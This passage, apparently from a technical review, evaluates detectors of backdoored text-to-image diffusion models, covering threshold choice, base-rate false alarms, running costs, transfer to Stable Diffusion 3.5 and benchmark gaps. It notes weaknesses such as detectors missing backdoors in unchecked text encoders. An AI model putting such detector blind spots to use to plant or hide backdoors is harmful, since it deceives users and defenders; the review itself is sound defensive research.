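In the DAA test, FTT's AUROC on IBA was 94.1% but its F1 score was 0.71%, because its threshold didn't suit the attack. FTT flags prompts that score below 2.5. Suppose three IBA prompts score 2.8, 2.9 and 3.0, and three clean prompts score 3.2, 3.4 and 3.6. Every IBA prompt scores lower than every clean one, so the AUROC is 100%. But no prompt scores below 2.5, so FTT flags nothing and its F1 score is zero. A threshold of 3.1 would separate the two groups.

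With the threshold used in the real test, FTT caught less than 1% of triggered prompts. By a rough calculation, which assumes the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 94.1% could catch about 71% of them with a threshold that raises false alarms on 5% of clean prompts.

Clean prompts score differently on different models, so permanently raising FTT's threshold isn't a solution. At a threshold of 2.5, FTT flagged about half of the clean prompts in T2IShield's own test on VillanDiffusion models. A defender can instead run clean prompts through the suspect model and choose the threshold that flags 5% of them. This controls false alarms without any triggered prompts, and NaviT2I and NDDL set their thresholds in a similar way. But the detector may still miss many triggered prompts. SET also learns its boundary from clean prompts, and it seems to have missed most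 of IBA's triggered prompts.

### A score that points the wrong way

CDA's AUROC of 5.5% on IBA in the SET test means that its scores separated backdoored prompts from clean ones but ranked them in the wrong order. Reversing the scores would help only a defender who already knew they were backwards, and the direction can change between tests of the same attack. In the DAA test, CDA ranked IBA prompts mostly in the right order, with an AUROC of 81.5%, which reversal would have lowered to 18.5%. UFID also changed direction, with an AUROC of 65.6% in the DAA test and 13.7% in the SET test.

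A defender who doesn't know whether an attack raises or lowers scores can flag both unusually high and unusually low ones. If we again assume bell curves of equal width, and allow false alarms on 5% of clean prompts, a defender who knew the right direction for CDA in the SET test would catch about 73% of IBA's triggered prompts. Splitting the false alarms between the two ends would reduce that to about 62%. The loss is modest, but it applies to every attack, including those for which the usual direction was right.

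### Base rates

In most of these tests, half of the prompts contain a trigger. In ordinary use, triggers would be rare, so most alarms from even a good detector would be false.

Suppose an image service receives a million prompts, of which 100 contain a trigger. A detector with 95% recall catches 95 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of clean prompts, it raises 5% × 999,900 = 49,995 false alarms. Only one flagged prompt in 527 contains a trigger, so the detector's precision is 0.19% and its F1 score is 0.38%. On a test with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, the same detector's precision and F1 score would both be 95%.

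For half of the alarms to be real, the detector can wrongly flag no more than about one clean prompt in 10,500. The usual tests are far too small to measure a rate that low. If a detector raises no false alarms on 1,000 clean prompts, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 per million clean prompts. Showing that the rate is low enough would take about 32,000 clean prompts with no false alarms.

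Counting alarms wouldn't reveal that the model has a backdoor either. With no triggers, the detector would flag about 50,000 prompts, give or take a few hundred by chance. The 100 triggered prompts raise the expected total by only 90.

Requiring a second detector to agree can help. If it has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent, about 2,500 false alarms and 90 correct detections remain, so one flagged prompt in 29 contains a trigger. But real detectors' errors are unlikely to be independent. Two detectors that both measure attention will probably flag the same unusual but harmless prompts.

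How much false alarms matter depends on what happens to the flagged prompts. Refusing 5% of customers' requests would be intolerable for most services. Sending the flagged prompts to a different model that the company trusts would do little harm, although a company with such a model might not need the suspect one. A larger share of the flags will also be correct if an investigator has already narrowed the search. If 100 of 1,000 prompts contain triggers, the same detector would catch 95 of them and raise 45 false alarms.

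### Time, access and clean examples

A service can check every prompt only with a detector that runs fast enough. Wang and colleagues timed their own detectors, as well as T2IShield and UFID, on an RTX 4090 graphics card. Their figures imply that each denoising step takes about 0.064 seconds, which we can use to roughly estimate the running times of detectors they didn't test.

| Detector | Access | Examples needed to set it up | Time per prompt |
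|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | Black-box | About 20 clean prompts | 47.2 s |
| T2IShield, FTT | White-box | Clean and triggered prompts, to choose the threshold | 3.18 s |
| T2IShield, CDA | White-box | Clean and triggered prompts, for training | 3.21 s |
| DAA-I | White-box | Clean and triggered prompts, to choose settings | 0.32 s |
| DAA-S | White-box | Clean and triggered prompts, to choose settings | 0.41 s |
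| NaviT2I | White-box | Clean prompts | About 0.5 s for a short caption (estimate) |
| SET | White-box | 1,000 clean prompts | About 1.9 s (estimate) |
| NDDL | White-box | Clean prompts | About 1.9 s to reach step 30 (estimate) |

A defender who uses the published settings for T2IShield or DAA doesn't need triggered prompts, but can't be sure the settings suit the model being inspected. DAA's settings come from 20 backdoored models.

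The times in the table include denoising that the model would do anyway for a clean prompt. Leaving that out changes how the methods rank by speed. FTT's own calculation takes 0.09 milliseconds, CDA's 13 and DAA-S's 39, so for a million prompts FTT adds 90 seconds, CDA 3.5 hours and DAA-S 11 hours. NaviT2I and SET have to run the U-Net extra times, so most of their time is added work. With UFID, checking a million prompts would take one graphics card about 18 months.

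UFID would be more practical as a second check. Running it only on the 50,090 prompts flagged in the earlier example would take 27 days on one card, or about a day on 27 cards. But a customer without access to the model's weights has to choose between UFID and BlackMirror, which takes about 25 seconds per prompt.

### Generators without separate cross-attention

Nearly all these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, where text influences the image through separate cross-attention layers. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has no such layers. It combines words and image positions in one sequence, where each item can attend to every other, so a single softmax divides an image position's attention among the words and the rest of the image.

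The first problem this causes is with thresholds. If each image position gives 30% of its attention to words and 70% to other parts of the picture, every number in the words' maps is 30% of what it would be in a separate cross-attention layer. FTT's distance score shrinks by the same factor, so a clean prompt that would have scored 4.0 scores 1.2, and FTT flags it. A new threshold would fix that, but only if the share of attention that goes to words is similar across prompts.

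In the U-Net versions of Stable Diffusion, a layer computes a word's key and value from the same text vector at every denoising step. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the text also attends to the image, so a word's vector changes as the image develops, and its attention map may change for reasons unrelated to a trigger. DAA would need new baselines for normal rates of change. For SET, scaling the attention scores would also alter how parts of the image attend to one another, making the text's contribution harder to isolate.

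The text encoders have also changed. Stable Diffusion 3 uses three, two from the CLIP family and one from the T5 family. DAA relies on the end marker's special position in CLIP's encoder. The end marker has no such position in T5's encoder, where every token can draw on every other. *Tuning Just Enough* reports that text-encoder backdoors also work on Stable Diffusion 3, and that which encoders are involved depends on the attacker's target. A defender who checks only one encoder could therefore miss the backdoor.

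Attention-based detectors might work with new thresholds on PixArt-Alpha, a transformer that keeps separate cross-attention layers. UFID measures only finished images, so in principle it doesn't need a U-Net, but it failed on both transformer models in the NDDL test, which means the lack of a U-Net isn't the only obstacle.

### What BackdoorDM standardises

Lin and colleagues presented BackdoorDM at NeurIPS in 2025, partly because the lack of a common benchmark made fair comparisons difficult. The benchmark puts nine attacks, four defences and five kinds of target into one framework and uses GPT-4o to score the pictures the same way for each, which makes attacks easier to compare.

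The benchmark reports detection rates only for TERD, which scores 100% on both measures. TERD did much worse on complex triggers in Truong and Le's test, so its perfect score probably depends on the triggers in the benchmark. For the other defences, Lin and colleagues measure how the model's behaviour changes after repair, and they describe the defences' effectiveness as limited.

In the benchmark, T2IShield's repair reduces every score to zero, including the score for following clean prompts. This would mean that the repaired model no longer follows any prompt. That is hard to reconcile with T2IShield's own tests, where the better of two editing methods brought triggered pictures much closer to clean ones. Either the repair or the scoring may have gone wrong.

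BackdoorDM therefore can't settle whether UFID detects Rickrolling. To do that, researchers would need to run the detectors on the same backdoored models with the same prompts. If they also published the score for each prompt, anyone could recalculate the AUROC, check its direction and try another threshold.

### Backdoors outside the laboratory

The DAA, SET and NDDL tests all used backdoors that researchers had planted for testing. The testers therefore knew which prompts contained triggers, but the detection rates describe only published attacks, mostly with the triggers and settings that their designers chose. An attacker distributing a backdoored model could choose different ones.

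These tests also don't estimate how common backdoored generators are, so the figure of 100 triggered prompts in a million is an assumption. If the true number were 10, the same detector would catch 9 or 10 of them and still raise about 50,000 false alarms.

The test of popular LoRA add-ons in *TokenScanner* is closer to real use, because people made and downloaded those files. But *TokenScanner* treats the add-ons as harmless when it counts NaviT2I's false alarms, so if one did contain a backdoor, a correct detection would be counted as a false alarm.
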